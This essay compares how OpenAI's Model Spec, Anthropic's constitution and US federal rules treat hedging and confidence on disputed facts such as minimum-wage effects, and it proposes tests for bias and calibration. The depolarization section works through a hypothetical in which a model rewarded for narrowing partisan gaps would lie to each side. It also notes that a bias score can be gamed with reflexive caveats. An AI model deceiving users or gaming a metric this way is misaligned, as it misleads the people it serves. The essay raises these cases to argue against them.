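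OpenAI's rules on uncertainty rank five results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order hasn't changed since 2024, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five results score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right then expects 0.8 points from a confident answer and 0.4 from a hedged one. With these scores, hedging is never the best choice, because a confident answer has the highest expected score above 50% and no answer has the highest below it. If a confident wrong answer scores −5 instead of −2, hedging is best between 50% and 80%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so whether a model should hedge depends on how heavily confident errors are penalized. OpenAI does ask for more caution when errors would do more harm, but a model could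 still give a flat "yes" to a claim with a five-in-six chance of being true.

The rule most relevant to graded confidence is that the assistant should, by default, use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer explicitly asks for them. Conversational wording is easier to read, but people on opposing sides can interpret the same word as different probabilities, as readers of climate reports did. The assistant may give ranges for quantities, such as the number of jobs an increase might eliminate, but by default it couldn't say "80% likely".

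OpenAI also gives its rules different levels of authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, while cues in how a user writes can override weaker defaults, called guidelines. "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, so a user who bluntly demands a straight answer might get fewer caveats without the model breaking that rule. Three small models behaved roughly this way in the experiment on demands. But the stronger rule against lying also tells the assistant to clarify uncertainty when needed, so the two rules conflict. OpenAI could fix this by allowing only an explicit instruction to override the default of expressing uncertainty about disputed facts, as it does for objectivity.

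OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 18, 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions like "Why do minimum wages always destroy jobs?" It also removed guidance for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention the rule on percentages, though a small edit could still have changed it.

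The public seems to like these principles in general. OpenAI compared people's preferences among answers with the rankings of a model that applied the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty and on objectivity. Disagreements clustered around subjects such as political content and criticism of conspiracy theories, where people may like the principle more than some of its results.

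### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document comes closer to asking for graded confidence. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should be calibrated, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, and should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". They describe giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people as "epistemic cowardice" and count it as a violation of honesty.

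Askell and Carlsmith want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. They say it should lean toward giving balanced information, not volunteer political opinions, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Economists have no consensus on the minimum wage, so a model could reasonably follow this passage by presenting both sides. It could also follow the passage on calibration by giving an estimate. Askell and Carlsmith don't explain how to combine the two, or whether the estimate should be a number. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, so they may have left this open on purpose.

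Anthropic also wants Claude to protect users' independence of thought. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to favor approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves, while still being willing to call false claims false. Giving reasons with a confidence estimate fits this aim better than giving the number alone, since a user can disagree with a reason.

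One trait that Anthropic trains into its models may work against calibration. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has used in training since early 2024, including one that describes the model's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". This resembles the default that OpenAI dropped. If someone thinks a claim is 20% likely, an estimate of 80% challenges their belief, so a model that followed this trait too strictly might give them a lower number. Anthropic calls this kind of training experimental and regularly revises the traits.

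### A test of even-handedness

In the same post, Anthropic reports a test of six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair asks for help with the same topic from opposite political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats, counterarguments or uncertainty.
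- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. A Claude model did the grading, which could favor Claude, but GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched the Claude model's 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

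None of the measures tests calibration. A model can raise its score for opposing perspectives by adding "however" to every response, regardless of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses, the highest share, but the score doesn't show whether it did so where the evidence called for it.

The even-handedness score could penalize a calibrated model. Graders look for evidence of similar strength in both answers, which makes sense if two users each want a persuasive essay. But some prompts ask what research supports a claim. If 60 good studies support one claim and five support its opposite, two honest answers will not be equally well supported. The test also covers only single replies to short prompts, so it would miss a model that gradually gives in to a user during a long argument. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might produce quite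 different results.

Google, xAI and Meta don't seem to publish rules as detailed as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic was able to test Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, but it tested Gemini without one. These instructions can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, but they are weak evidence of what the company aimed for in training.

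### What the US government requires

The US government has set its own rules for the models it buys. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), established two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

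That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the order's sentence on uncertainty word for word, but its statement of the neutrality principle omits diversity, equity and inclusion, the order's one example of a dogma. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the guidance reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than like the politically charged order behind it. Companies that want federal contracts must also measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

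Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal policies (Government Executive, 2025), and the guidance also calls for them to modify existing contracts. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a procurement letter applying the principles to its own purchases.

A model could probably satisfy the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty by saying "the evidence is mixed," even if 95% of the evidence supported one side. An agency that wanted calibration would have to ask the company for separate test results. Political bias disclosures wouldn't be enough, because a company could report a good score on a bias test like Anthropic's without checking calibration.

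### Four policies

On disputed factual questions, such as the effects of the minimum wage, a developer could tell its models to decline to judge, present both sides, state a verdict, or give a graded estimate with reasons.

Declining to answer makes sense when the model's estimate would be little better than a guess. If millions of people trust an assistant, declining prevents one mistake from reaching all of them. But an assistant does have useful information about minimum wages, and a user who gets no answer may turn to a partisan source. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that it favors the status quo. Users may also misread the refusal. When fact-checking bots called headlines "unverifiable", people usually came to trust those headlines less.

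Presenting both sides has the best record of seeming fair, at least on questions of value, where users on both sides gave balanced answers similar approval. On questions of fact, it risks false balance. Giving each side space in proportion to its support doesn't fully solve this. If the chance of job losses is five in six, an assistant might spend 250 words arguing that losses will happen and 50 arguing that they won't, but few readers would work out that probability from the word counts. The less likely side might also need more words because its argument is more complicated.

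A flat verdict is best when there is almost no doubt. Saying that the Earth is 99.9% likely to be round is unnecessary and might even create doubt, since people seem to react more to the presence of uncertainty than to its size. Flat verdicts are riskier on less certain questions, such as the effects of the minimum wage. Suppose an assistant gave flat verdicts on 60 independent claims, each with a five-in-six chance of being true. About ten verdicts would be wrong, and everyone who asked would get the same ten errors. If most of those errors favored one party, the other would have good reason to call the assistant partisan.

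People who would accept different risks of job losses can all use the same graded estimate. The main drawback is that the number can look like a measurement when it is partly a judgment. An assistant's 80% might rest on careful reading of the evidence or be a habit of speech, and users can't easily tell which.

Graded estimates can have undue influence at scale, because an error in the assistant's estimate reaches everyone who asks it the question. A newspaper columnist can make the same mistake, but other columnists will make different ones. If the assistant gives its reasons, users have a chance to catch the error, although long explanations also make people trust an answer more than they should.

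A specification could combine these policies by asking for a plain verdict when the model's confidence is above about 98%, a graded estimate when the evidence is less decisive, and a fair description of competing views when the question is about values. If the model has no defensible estimate, it should explain what is missing. The 98% threshold is arbitrary, but a phrase like "almost certainly" can make the change from verdict to estimate less abrupt.

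### A sample answer

Suppose someone asks whether a $17 federal minimum wage would cost jobs. An assistant could answer as follows:

| Text of the answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| Probably. I'd put the chance that it would reduce employment at about 80%. | Estimate |
| In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office studied a bill to reach $17 by 2029. On average, its simulations showed 0.7 million more people without jobs, about 0.4% of the workforce. Its figures imply roughly a one-in-six chance of no loss, and the same chance of a loss above 1.4 million. | Evidence, from another forecaster's estimate |
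| The median published study implies that raising a group's pay by 10% cuts its employment by about 1.3%. | Evidence |
| Economists disagree partly because some count jobs and others count jobs per head of population. | Evidence |
| I started from the budget office's figures, which imply about 83%. I went slightly lower because a comparison of restaurants across US states found almost no change in employment. | Reasoning behind the estimate |
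| I'd go higher if the studies that count jobs held up, and lower if large increases in low-wage states turned out to do little harm. | What would change the estimate |
| Whether the increase is worth it depends on how you weigh higher pay for most low-wage workers against lost jobs for others. | Value judgment, left to the user |

The step from 83% to 80% is the weakest part because no formula produces it, and another careful reader might have stayed at 83% or gone down to 70%. But a user who sees the step can reject it and keep the rest. A shorter version with only the estimate, the budget office's figures and the value judgment would be enough for most people.

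An assistant can also slant an answer like this through its choice of cutoff, without changing any probability. "There's a one-in-six chance that it costs more than 1.4 million jobs" and "There's a one-in-six chance that it costs no jobs at all" both match the budget office's figures, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Even the phrase "reduce employment" can slant the answer, since it would cover a loss of a thousand jobs. A specification should therefore require the assistant to state the likely size of an effect along with its probability, and to use the same cutoffs for everyone.

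This answer seems compatible with Anthropic's constitution and the federal principles. Under OpenAI's October 2025 default, the assistant would have to drop the 80% and keep "probably", unless the user asked for a number. It could presumably keep the budget office's figures, because they describe someone else's uncertainty.

### Should depolarization be a goal?

A developer could go further and train a model to bring opposed groups together. There is a real case for this, because disagreement about basic facts makes governing harder, and an assistant with many users will affect that disagreement whether or not its developer plans for it.

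But training a model only to narrow the gap between the two sides would reward it for lying. In the minimum-wage example, opponents start at 90% and supporters at 20%. If both sides have a trust weight of 0.3, an honest answer narrows the gap from 70 points to 49. If the assistant instead tells opponents that the chance is 0% and supporters that it is 100%, they end up at 63% and 44%, which is a gap of 19 points. Under these assumptions, telling each side that it is completely wrong narrows the gap the most. The experimental bots that argued against every user did something similar, though much more mildly.

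Choosing a confidence level to make the user agree with the other party would violate both companies' rules. OpenAI tells the assistant not to change its stance on facts to suit the user, and Anthropic wants Claude to basically never deceive anyone. Askell and Carlsmith also consider it a red flag for manipulation if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone. An assistant could comfortably explain that it said 80% because the evidence supports 80%, but it would have more trouble explaining that it chose the number for its effect on the user.

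Neither company makes depolarization a goal for its models. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. Askell and Carlsmith mention resolving disagreements as one reason people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, which makes agreement a hoped-for result of honesty.

Developers should probably measure polarization without rewarding the model for reducing it. The measurements could still help them choose between equally accurate formats. If "likely, about 80%" and "about 80%" leave users equally well informed, but the first leaves the parties closer together, a developer can choose it without misleading anyone. A polite tone is also easier to justify as a way to reduce hostility, because it doesn't require changing the estimate.

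### Tests a developer could run

A model may not follow even a well-written rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which usually describes behavior up to three months in the future. Outside researchers have also worked on measuring compliance with developers' rules, for example in *SpecEval* (2025). OpenAI's published test prompts cover all the text-only parts of the Model Spec, but OpenAI calls the result a "low-resolution" view because the set is small, so disputed facts need more detailed tests.

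The simplest test is to ask the same factual question many times, with background details that suggest the user is a Democrat, a Republican or nobody in particular, and compare the answers. OpenAI's fairness rule already includes a version of this, in which the same proof has to get the same grade whether the student is called Mike or Maria. If a model's estimates for a given user typically vary by about 10 points between attempts, 100 answers per identity would measure the difference between two identities to within about 3 points. Testers should also compare the reasons, the cutoffs and the hedges, and repeat the test at the end of long arguments and with blunt questions. The simulated users should argue without adding new evidence, because evidence can legitimately change the estimate.

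A model can pass that test and still be biased, if it gives everyone the same slanted number. To detect this, testers can mirror the evidence. They invent a policy, write ten studies of it, eight finding job losses and two finding gains, and ask the model how the policy affects jobs. Then they swap the findings and ask again. If the model gives a 75% chance of losses in the first version, it should give about a 75% chance of gains in the second. A model that leans toward predicting losses will fail, but the failure might reflect reasonable background knowledge about similar policies, so testers should include topics where the model has little to go on.

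These tests don't involve real users, so developers also need comprehension checks to find out whether people understand the answers. They could ask people who have read the sample answer what probability the assistant gave, whether 80% refers to workers or to the chance of any job losses, and how large a loss the assistant expects. They should report the results separately for each party. If opponents of the increase remember 90% and supporters remember 65%, the format has failed even though both groups saw the same number.

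Developers should measure trust by party as well, preferably from changes in belief. With one user, the calculation is:

trust weight = (belief after − belief before) / (AI's estimate − belief before)

A supporter who goes from 20% to 35% after hearing 70% has a weight of 15/50, or 0.3. The formula doesn't work for people who already agree with the assistant, since someone who goes from 68% to 71% would have a meaningless weight of 1.5. Testers should therefore estimate the weight for each group as a whole, and subtract the drift in a control group that answers twice without seeing an estimate. They should also count the people who stop using the assistant, since a party's trust weight could look high only because its most distrustful members have left.

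Developers should decide in advance what counts as a failure, and publish the results for claims that favor each side. Otherwise they could test many disputed claims and report only those where their model looked fair.
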